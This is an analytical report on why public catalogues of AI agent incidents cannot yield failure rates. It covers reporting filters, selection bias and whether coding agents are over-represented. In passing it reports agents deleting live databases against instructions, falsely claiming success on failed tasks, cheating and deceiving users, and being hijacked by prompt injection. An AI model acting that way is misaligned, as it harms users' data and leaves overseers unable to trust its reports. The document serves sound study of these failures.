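# Sampling and Reporting Bias in What Is Known About Failures of Deployed AI Agents

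## Why is a list of agent failures not a failure rate?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that runs the model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. People who deploy, insure or regulate agents want to know how often agents fail. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often have no consensus even on how to gauge this for single agents.

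A deployment is one agent in real use by one organisation or person, such as an insurer's claims-processing agent. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop, such as handling a single claim. A failure is a run in which the agent did not do what its user asked, or did something it should not have done, such as paying a claim that the policy excludes. An incident is a failure or attack that somebody noticed and recorded as a distinct event. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists that event under its own number in a catalogue of 487 public records.

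Knowledge of agent failures comes from several sources. Incident databases collect news stories and other public reports. Users post complaints and screenshots. Public code repositories preserve the changes that coding agents made, and some users share session logs, which record an agent's actions step by step. Model developers disclose some failures of their own systems. Case studies describe single projects, and firms answer surveys about theirs. None of these sources starts from a complete list of runs. Kumar and colleagues write that their catalogue samples public disclosure rather than agent runs, and they decline to estimate a failure rate from it.

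### Reports, exposure and failure rate

A raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the record. For agent failures the relation is

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × inclusion probability

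Exposure here is the number of runs in which a failure could have occurred. The failure rate is the share of those runs that fail. The inclusion probability is the chance that a given failure is recorded. An example with two invented agents shows how the three interact.

| | Coding agent | Claims-processing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 5,000 |
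| Inclusion probability | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected reports | 5 | 1 |

Ranking the two agents by number of reports gets the order wrong. The claims agent fails five times as often as the other agent but has a fifth as many reports, so the comparison is off by a factor of 25, the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities. Chance adds further error when counts are this low. If reports arrive independently of one another, an agent with one expected report will have none about 37% of the time, and a reader may mistakenly conclude that it is safe.

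The failure rate cannot be worked out from the number of reports either, because the share of failures that get reported is unknown. Five reports from a million runs are equally consistent with a 0.1% failure rate where 1 failure in 200 is reported and a 2% failure rate where 1 in 4,000 is. In most cases the number of runs is also unknown.

Automated driving has had this problem for years. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns readers that its crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or distance, so a company with more crashes may simply operate more vehicles over many more miles. Crashes are also not equally likely to enter the data. NHTSA notes that some companies supply fuller data sooner because their vehicles transmit it automatically. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that crash counts are observed events and become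 estimates of risk only once somebody defines the exposure. The unit of exposure matters too, since a mile in city traffic doesn't carry the same risk as a mile on a quiet suburban road. Similarly, a million day-long programming tasks give an agent far more opportunities to go wrong than a million short look-ups, though both count as a million runs.

### Six filters between a failure and the record

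Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and scope. They were describing AI harms in general, but the funnel fits agents well. A failure's inclusion probability is the product of its probabilities of passing each filter in turn.

A list of agent failures leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Failures are easier to detect in programming, because software can check the output and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where a qualified practitioner has to do the checking. In ordinary office work, a wrong result can look like a right one. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose database query runs without error but groups the figures by the wrong key.

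Agents also claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from a benchmark that checks the final state of the database. The agent ended 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs by claiming that it had completed the task. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. These percentages come from test runs and may not carry over to deployments, and the telecom tasks may differ from the others in further ways. Still, the gap suggests that false claims of success depend a good deal on whether anyone besides the agent can check the result.

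Evidence from real use is more limited. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks reported nothing wrong, and people found roughly 70% of them by noticing something odd in the output. Wu selected failures that the tests had missed, so the 70% does not describe failures in general, and the study could not include failures that were still undetected when it ended.

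A person can notice a harm without recognising that an agent's failure contributed to it. A customer whose refund never arrives may blame the shop or the bank. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, imagine a support agent that gives generic advice whenever a cap on requests keeps it from looking up the customer's orders. To the customer, this would look like mediocre service. Failures are most likely to go unrecognised when the agent is one component among many. An overpaid claim, for example, may be recorded as a clerk's mistake. Ezell and colleagues observe that even when an agent is the obvious suspect, public databases usually lack the logs and reasoning traces needed to establish the cause.

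Somebody then has to record the failure, and the record has to survive. Failures that people fix and forget are left off the list. In Wu's system, obvious crashes counted as routine operations and received no written analysis. Records can also be wrong. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the diagnosis pipeline logged their empty output as normal. If a firm deletes its logs after a month, it can't use them to investigate a failure it discovers later.

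Some failures stay out of the public record because the only people who saw them have reason to keep quiet. A programmer whose own agent wipes a disk can post a screenshot the same evening, but an employee who finds that an agent has mispaid a thousand claims generally can't disclose it. Legal duties to report add less to the public record than one might expect. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities that have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers and only the most serious events.

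Even a publicly reported failure may not make it into an incident database. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, depends on contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to have read. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works from clusters of news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares recorded incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, lists among its limitations that reliance on media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies. A failure described only in a forum thread is unlikely to be recorded. Databases can also overcount. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for weeks may appear as several entries.

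The last filter is scope, the database's own definition of what belongs in it. The AI Incident Database covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". An agent that works for an hour and returns nothing usable has failed, but it does not qualify because it harmed nobody. Kumar and colleagues exclude non-generative systems that rank or approve applicants, and acknowledge that their catalogue therefore cannot support general claims about automated discrimination. Their scope also includes events that are not failures in use, such as researchers' demonstrations of an attack.

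Each filter acts on what the previous one let through, so the pass rates multiply. Six filters that each pass half of the failures leave one in 64, or about 1.6%. A single strict filter can remove most of the failures by itself. If five filters pass 90% each and one passes 1%, about 0.6% remain. Each pass rate has to be measured among only the failures that reached that filter, because the filters are related. For example, a dramatic failure is easier to notice and also more likely to make the news.

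Small differences at each stage compound in the same way. The inclusion probabilities of the two invented agents, 1 in 200 and 1 in 5,000, correspond to passing about 41% and 24% of failures at every filter. A gap of that size would be unremarkable at any single stage, but over six stages it reverses the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues place sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to vocal English-speaking consumers at the high end of inclusion probability, and slow, diffuse harm without an institutional record at the low end, but they attach no numbers to these classes. A misbehaving coding agent with an annoyed owner is closer to the high end, while a claims agent that underpays slightly is closer to the low end.

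### Sampling frames and selection bias

Statisticians call this problem selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases we observe differ systematically from those we don't. Collecting more reports reduces chance error, but it doesn't reduce selection bias if the new reports arrive through the same filters.

Survey results depend on the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling*, a chapter of teaching material on surveys, gives the example of a household survey that uses a list of telephone numbers. It excludes every household without a telephone, however many calls the interviewers make. Statistics Canada therefore separates the target population, which one wants to observe, from the survey population, which one can observe, and the results hold only for the latter. For agents, the target population is all runs in deployment,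 while the frame of an incident database is in effect the stream of published reports. That frame leaves out unreported failures and also successful runs, which are needed for the denominator of a failure rate.

In a probability sample, every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances may be unequal. If the two inclusion probabilities in the example above were known, each of the five reports on the coding agent would represent 200 failures and the single report on the claims agent would represent 5,000. The estimates would then be 1,000 and 5,000, which rank the two agents correctly. A convenience sample, such as a collection of user posts or a survey of volunteers, consists of whoever was easy to reach or chose to answer, and nobody knows the chances of selection. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, a review article in survey methodology, identifies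 these unknown chances as the real difficulty, because probability samples can be lopsided too, but their known chances permit a correction. Removing the bias of a convenience sample requires outside information about the population.

### What a rising count can mean

A rising count of reported failures may reflect more use of agents, more attention to their failures or a higher failure rate, and the growth factors of the three multiply. If the same fraction of failures is recorded every year, reports grow as fast as failures, which can make the trend more informative than the total. But that fraction seldom stays constant, and even if it did, failures would still grow with use, without agents becoming less reliable.

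In an example involving chatbots rather than agents, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to a third. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, so someone reading only the database would have seen a sixfold deterioration. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues calculated only a 59% probability that such conversations became more common while harm per conversation fell.

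Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched screenshots and transcripts shared on X for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and of related misbehaviour such as ignoring instructions. They counted 65 incidents in the month from mid-October 2025 and 319 in the month to mid-March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that appeared to report such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growth in posts does not explain the whole increase. But the count also depends on how much people use agents and how often they post good evidence of failures. If use had tripled over those months and users had become 63% more likely to post convincing evidence of a given failure, the count would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could reflect changed behaviour, more use of agents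 and more attention to good evidence.

Attention can also have the opposite effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might price agent risk, notes that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that growing under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect. Developers' disclosures are also biased, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A firm that starts checking its agent's work properly will record more failures even if the agent hasn't changed.

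## What is in the public catalogues of agent incidents?

The Agent Incident Registry covers events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, the day Kumar and colleagues froze it for analysis. They searched 17 source channels, including older incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic papers, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record needed a source that the curators could retrieve and a quotation from it that established the event. The curators excluded another 52 leads that lacked this support. Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many people it affected.

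### Four routes into the Registry

Kumar and colleagues label each record by how the event became public and by whether harm was realised, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence.

| Route to disclosure | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible disclosure (a researcher or vendor reports a flaw in a shipped product) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| In the wild (an attack, or an attempt at one, in real use) | 110 | 92 |
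| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 records, of which only 5 (about 2%) involve realised harm. Attacks in the wild and safety failures account for another 202, of which 179 (89%) involve realised harm. The figure for the whole catalogue, 38%, is an average across both groups, so it depends mainly on how many records of each kind the curators happened to find. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That record counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer, so it lowers the average.

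For claims about what agents themselves do, Kumar and colleagues narrow the catalogue to 336 records in which a generative system took the action, excluding self-driving cars and cases where a person acted on an AI's advice. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. This share doesn't measure how often agent incidents cause harm, because it depends on how much researchers publish, and 242 of the records came from their disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers had published half as many findings, with the same proportion of them harmful, the share would have been 37% without any agent behaving differently.

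The 24% share of records with realised harm also depends on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources, which account for half the records, it is 40%. The usual 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats records as independent. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to 15–38%. Even the wider interval describes uncertainty only within the collection and can't be read as a range for agents in general.

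The labels are another source of error. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person checked all 487 records while able to see the first person's answers, so the catalogue doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. In 113 records, it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. Among all records of agents acting, the share with realised harm is 33% as coded, but it could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are classified. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest that bears on what they collected and how they coded it. A correction process independent of the company was planned but not yet running when the catalogue was frozen.

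### Does harm rise with autonomy?

In the Registry, more autonomous agents appear to do more harm. Its autonomy label describes how independently an agent acted in the incident, regardless of the product's marketing. The Replit agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval, but within a task a user had given it. The last column below is calculated from the counts that Kumar and colleagues publish for the 336 records.

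| Autonomy in the event | Records | Realised harm | Attacks in the wild and safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The two percentage columns rise almost together. When only attacks in the wild and safety failures are counted, harm is common at every level of autonomy: 6 of 7 records for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated systems, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous ones and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. Most of the apparent rise in harm with autonomy therefore comes from differences in the mix of disclosure routes.

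That mix has at least two possible explanations. Fully autonomous agents may go wrong more often in use, which would add many field events to the catalogue. Or researchers may prefer to attack assistants and coding tools because those are widely sold products they can buy and test, which would make many of the entries for those products harmless demonstrations. Choosing between them would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy, which the Registry doesn't have.

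Kumar and colleagues also used direct standardisation to estimate what each group's harm share would be if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. For the full catalogue, the estimates are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table. The gradient nearly disappears, but this is not evidence that autonomy is harmless. They warn against relying on these figures because the mix they used as the standard is itself a product of selective disclosure, and because the approval-gated group has only one or two records of attacks in the wild and of safety failures, too few to support an adjustment.

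### Attackers in the laboratory and accidents in use

Sampling and reporting bias also affects which causes of incidents appear in the catalogues. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 199 met its inclusion criteria. Of those 199, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 72 caused harm in the wild, 28 came from vendors' evaluations and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns.

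Following untrusted instructions is the most common cause in this catalogue, at 41%. The typical case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. But prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations and only 2 of the 72 cases of real-world harm. Of those 72 cases, 62 involved no attacker. The agent did roughly what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live site.

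A firm that set its priorities by the whole catalogue would worry mostly about hidden instructions, but it would hardly worry about them if it looked only at the 72. Neither approach is safe, because the 72 are also a selected group. Firms readily notice a deleted database but may never discover an injection that quietly copies customer records.

The catalogues disagree on how much harm involves an attacker. The Registry records 78 attacks in the wild and safety failures in which a generative agent caused actual harm, and 34 of them (44%) had no adversary. The share is 86% in the catalogue of Wang, Alam and colleagues, partly because they leave out incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner and count attack campaigns separately. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security vendor Cyera, has 188 cases without attackers, about twice the Registry's 92.

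### Why the developer that publishes most looks worst

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, keeps a narrower list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, each scored for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

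Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of the companies' models. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's testing and behaviour, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of these 24 cases involve a single model, Mythos Preview, and none come from Google's or Meta's public documents. Companies shared the last 2 cases anonymously.

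METR included every public incident that it found described in enough detail. If two developers each see 40 such incidents, and one describes 20 of them while the other describes 2, the first will have ten times as many entries. Ranking developers by number of entries therefore favors those that publish less. Differences in how hard developers look for failures distort the counts further. Readers can't tell from these counts whether Anthropic's models misbehave more than others. A fair comparison would require searching a known number of runs from each developer in the same way.

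METR's own 18 cases are also a selection. Its evaluators judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, then picked the most interesting after a quick, ad hoc review. The share of cases with a given feature, such as the 25 of 44 that combine overreach with deception, therefore depends partly on what METR found interesting.

METR also reports that no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring about the known cases but is only weak evidence about unknown ones, because a case in which the agent did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe incidents.

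### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover AI of every kind. People decide what goes into the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), 96 named submitters had contributed to a collection of some 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains. Editors also look for incidents themselves.

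The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. The methodology page gives the output as about 10 items a day in one place and about 30 in another.

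These methods produce collections that differ greatly in size. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to a quarterly roundup by its editor, Daniel Atherton. In mid-November 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many. Some of the monitor's entries on agents don't describe an agent failing. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is based on an industry report about security breaches, and OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026) is based on academic studies of missing safety disclosures.

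The share of agent incidents in these databases depends heavily on the definition of an agent incident. Of the 109 new entries in *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026), 7 (6%) are agentic or workflow failures, and a few more are among the cybersecurity cases. The largest group, with 22 entries, is scams that use faked images, video or voices.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found a much higher share using a broader definition that counted chatbots as agents with little autonomy. They searched the AI Incident Database, which had 1,505 entries on 17 June 2026, and AIAAIC, a similar hand-curated repository with 2,249. In 695 incidents, or 19% of all entries, an agent had failed in its dealings with people. When they checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had missed, 23 also qualified, which suggests a true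 share of about a quarter. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only 6 appeared in both repositories.

No comparable figure exists for the OECD monitor. It records harm type, severity, country and those affected, but Kumar and colleagues found no explicit coding of how an agent was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) plots agent incidents next to the monitor's total, but the agent incidents come from a different list, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of the monitor's incidents that involve agents.

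AIAAIC also relies on English-language reporting, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children. The Registry is similarly limited because Kumar and colleagues searched in English.

One editor's searches can noticeably change the mix of incidents in a catalogue. Atherton spent part of early 2026 searching Balkan and other southeastern European news for incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scam entries in that quarter's batch come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those nine describe events from 2023 or 2024. A reader who assumed the batch reflected events in early 2026 would mistake the results of this search for a wave of Balkan scams. Nobody has reported a similar search for agent failures in other languages.

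Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect journalists writing in any language to pass over technical misbehaviour. The OECD tries to allow for changing media attention by comparing incidents with all AI news. In January 2026 the OECD team behind the monitor reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of AI-related events. The OECD has since written on its site that the share is falling. But the amount of AI news may grow faster or slower than the number of agent runs.

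**Uncertain cases.** Editors of the AI Incident Database hedge incident titles with "reportedly" and "allegedly". Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of hard case, including harms with no clear start or end. Editors could count the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to accuse families of fraud, as one incident or as one per family. Popular systems repeat the same failure for many users, and the editors have proposed filing repeats as "variants" of a known incident. If an agent deletes the wrong folder for 500 people, the database may therefore count one incident or 500. Other harms are spread so thinly across society that no individual victim stands out.

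Sometimes nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that their core editing method doesn't explicitly address this uncertainty. One classification scheme applied afterwards does address it, by marking each technical cause as known or potential, but at the time it covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

The OECD monitor uses language models to make these judgements, and the OECD states that it doesn't independently verify the articles. The monitor classed one report of job losses as an incident because the text clearly linked an AI system to harm, even though its automated explanation described the report as "unverified and anonymous".

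### What a catalogue can establish

Selection bias makes failure rates calculated from the catalogues unreliable, but a single well-documented case is enough to show that a coding agent can delete a live database, however unusual the case and however it came to light. Such cases are useful to people who design tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the Registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case in InjecAgent involves an attacker's hidden instruction, whereas the Registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker. An agent could pass the entire benchmark and still have a weakness that has already caused people to lose data.

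Wang, Alam and colleagues checked each of their 253 incidents against the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

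Researchers can also use catalogue entries to design experiments. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline in 108 versions, nearly all with a control that lacked only the supposed cause. In the control for the Replit incident, tests used a temporary database instead of the live one. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% of control runs. With older models and repaired set-ups included, the harm reappeared in 89% of the versions. This is good evidence that the hazards are real and still affect newer models. The percentages apply only when the hazard is present, and we can't determine from the catalogue how often that happens in ordinary use.

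Catalogues are much weaker evidence that a kind of failure does not occur than that it does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure, and the 23 incidents their search had missed all fitted those types. That suggests the 12 types cover what the two repositories contain. But a type of failure that never reaches the news, such as a small and steady error in a firm's internal accounts, would be missing from both the original incidents and the check.

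## Are coding agents over-represented?

Several of the best-known agent failures, including the Replit deletion, happened during software work. In another case, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and wiped the live data of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, causing a 30-hour outage.

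Coding agents are over-represented if their share of recorded failures is larger than their share of some baseline, such as agents' actions, runs or deployments. The answer can depend on which baseline is used. If coding agents accounted for half of recorded failures, half of runs and a tenth of deployments, they would be over-represented fivefold relative to deployments but not over-represented relative to runs.

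Coding agents' share of recorded failures is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues treat them as one of twelve kinds of system in their Registry but don't report how many records each kind has. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sort their 695 incidents by type of failure and by autonomy rather than by field of work. Coding tools feature in 6 of the 12 examples they chose to illustrate high-autonomy failures and in none of the 12 low-autonomy examples, which mostly involve chatbots and voice assistants. Hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but coding tools may be prominent among agents that act on their own and still be scarce in the press record as a whole, because 65% of the incidents are low-autonomy.

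### Coding's share of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API that other firms use to build on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. Claude classified the calls by field, and nearly 50% were in software engineering. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling error is below half a percentage point, but the result covers only one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

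*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and found a much more even spread across fields. Of 69 deployed agents, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. Respondents could name several fields. These three percentages alone add up to 134%, so technology received at most 36% of all answers. Technology also covers more than coding, and could include an agent that answers a software company's customers. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

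*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) provides another baseline, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from more than 70 providers. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens (the units of text that models read and write) in early 2025 to over 50% late that year. But programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If total length, including responses, differed by the same factor, programming's half of the tokens would come from only 20–25% of requests. These requests include ordinary chat as well as agents.

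*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public tools built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly reflect developers trying out tools. On Smithery, a registry with data on how often agents use its tools, the IT share was 80%. Stein also compiled figures from earlier studies, including one on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

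| Unit | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public agent tools (Stein) | Software and IT | 90% |
| Public agent tools (Stein) | Software and IT | 67% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Programming | over 50% |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API (Anthropic) | Software engineering | nearly 50% |
| Surveyed deployments, several answers allowed (Pan and colleagues) | Technology | 48% |
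| Queries to Comet, 2025 (Stein) | Computer and mathematical work | 30% |
| Workers worldwide (Stein) | Computer and mathematical jobs | 1.8% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because the categories and populations differ too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) does isolate it, by comparing use of OpenAI's agent Codex and its chatbot ChatGPT by both users and output tokens. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens. Among users in organisations, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

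Codex began as a coding tool, but people other than developers increasingly use it. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about 20% of its more than 5 million weekly users in June were knowledge workers rather than developers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that enterprise users grew 108-fold in legal work and 5-fold in engineering between February and August. The starting number of legal users is unknown and was probably small, so these growth figures don't show what share of users work in law. If a firm had 1,000 engineers and 10 lawyers using Codex in February, growth at these rates would give it 5,000 engineers and 1,080 lawyers by August, raising the lawyers' share from 1% to 18%. Usage shares from early 2026 may therefore be a badly outdated baseline for failures reported that autumn.

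This growth also makes the term "coding agent" less precise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Only 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, while data analysis and writing documents roughly doubled to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An editor would count a botched sales report as a coding agent's failure when classifying incidents by product, but not when classifying them by task.

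### How sampling tool calls favours busy deployments

Anthropic's researchers warn that their sample of tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software projects with repeated file edits. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. A deployment's chance of supplying a sampled call is proportional to the number of calls it makes, so the sample is representative of calls but not of deployments.

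Suppose 100 coding deployments each make 1,800 calls a day, and 900 other deployments each make 200. Someone draws 1,000 of the day's calls at random.

| | Coding | Other | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Calls per deployment | 1,800 | 200 | |
| All calls | 180,000 | 180,000 | 50% |
| Expected calls in the sample | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Sample after weighting | 500/1,800 = 0.28 | 500/200 = 2.5 | 10% |

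The last row corrects the bias by giving each sampled call a weight of one divided by the number of calls its deployment made. A deployment with nine times as many calls is nine times as likely to be drawn, but each of its calls counts for a ninth as much, so the two effects cancel. The same weights correct other averages, such as the number of calls per deployment. Deployments in this example average 360 calls a day, but an unweighted average over sampled calls would give 1,000.

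Analysts can also correct the total share directly. If coding makes up a share *c* of calls, and the average coding deployment makes *r* times as many calls as the average other deployment, then

coding's share of deployments = *c* / (*c* + *r*(1 − *c*))

With *c* at 50%, the result is 50% if *r* is 1, 25% if *r* is 3 and 10% if *r* is 9. Nobody can convert Anthropic's figure into a share of deployments without knowing *r*. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, makes that conversion without it. In the invented example, 90% of deployments are outside software, although software accounts for half of the calls.

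A failure rate per run requires another baseline. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, a typical session has about four prompts, and each leads to around ten actions, which suggests some 40 actions per session. If coding runs in the example take 40 calls and other runs take 10, there are 4,500 coding runs and 18,000 others, so coding makes up 20% of runs. To estimate a rate per run, each call should be weighted by one over the number of calls in its run. Anthropic can't easily apply this weight to its public API sample because it has no reliable way to link those calls into sessions.

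### Heavier use and easier observation

Coding's prominence partly reflects real use. Anthropic notes that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. One reason is that they can test an agent's code by running it. This makes them more willing to trust the agent, so they use it more. It also helps them catch mistakes sooner, so failures are more likely to be recorded. An analyst therefore can't attribute the effect of testable output entirely to greater use or entirely to better detection.

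Other causes mainly make coding agents easier to observe. Coding agents often leave public traces of their work, such as a note crediting Claude Code with a change. Stein used such traces to detect AI assistance in 28% of the projects that publish agent tools. The traces of a claims-processing agent, by contrast, stay in an insurer's private systems. Researchers can also collect users' complaints about coding agents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, as in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026).

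Many people who study agents are programmers, and they are likely to search the sources they know. Kumar and colleagues, for example, searched reports about coding agents but list no source devoted to bookkeeping or insurance, although press and court records could describe failures in those fields.

Coding agents could be heavily over-represented in the record just because their failures are easier to observe. If they accounted for half of all runs and failed as often as other agents, but their failures were five times as likely to be recorded, they would make up 83% of recorded failures. The share would be the same if coding agents failed five times as often and all failures were equally likely to be recorded.

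### Is the attention to coding proportionate?

There is a reasonable case that the attention to coding agents is proportionate. Coding accounts for about half of the actions in Anthropic's sample and over half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Every action is an opportunity for a mistake, so counting actions is the right way to find where most mistaken actions occur, and for that purpose there is no size bias to correct. Research on coding agents also covers a growing amount of work outside software, since lawyers and salespeople now use the same products. Coding may be under-represented relative to its share of actions in collections built from news, which give much of their space to scams and chatbots.

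This argument is weaker for failed runs, because failures don't necessarily rise in proportion to calls. An agent that writes faulty code, runs a test and fixes the fault has made several extra calls without failing at its task. Even if coding agents' share of recorded failures matches their share of use, the record could still be biased, because a low failure rate could be offset by a high chance that each failure is recorded.

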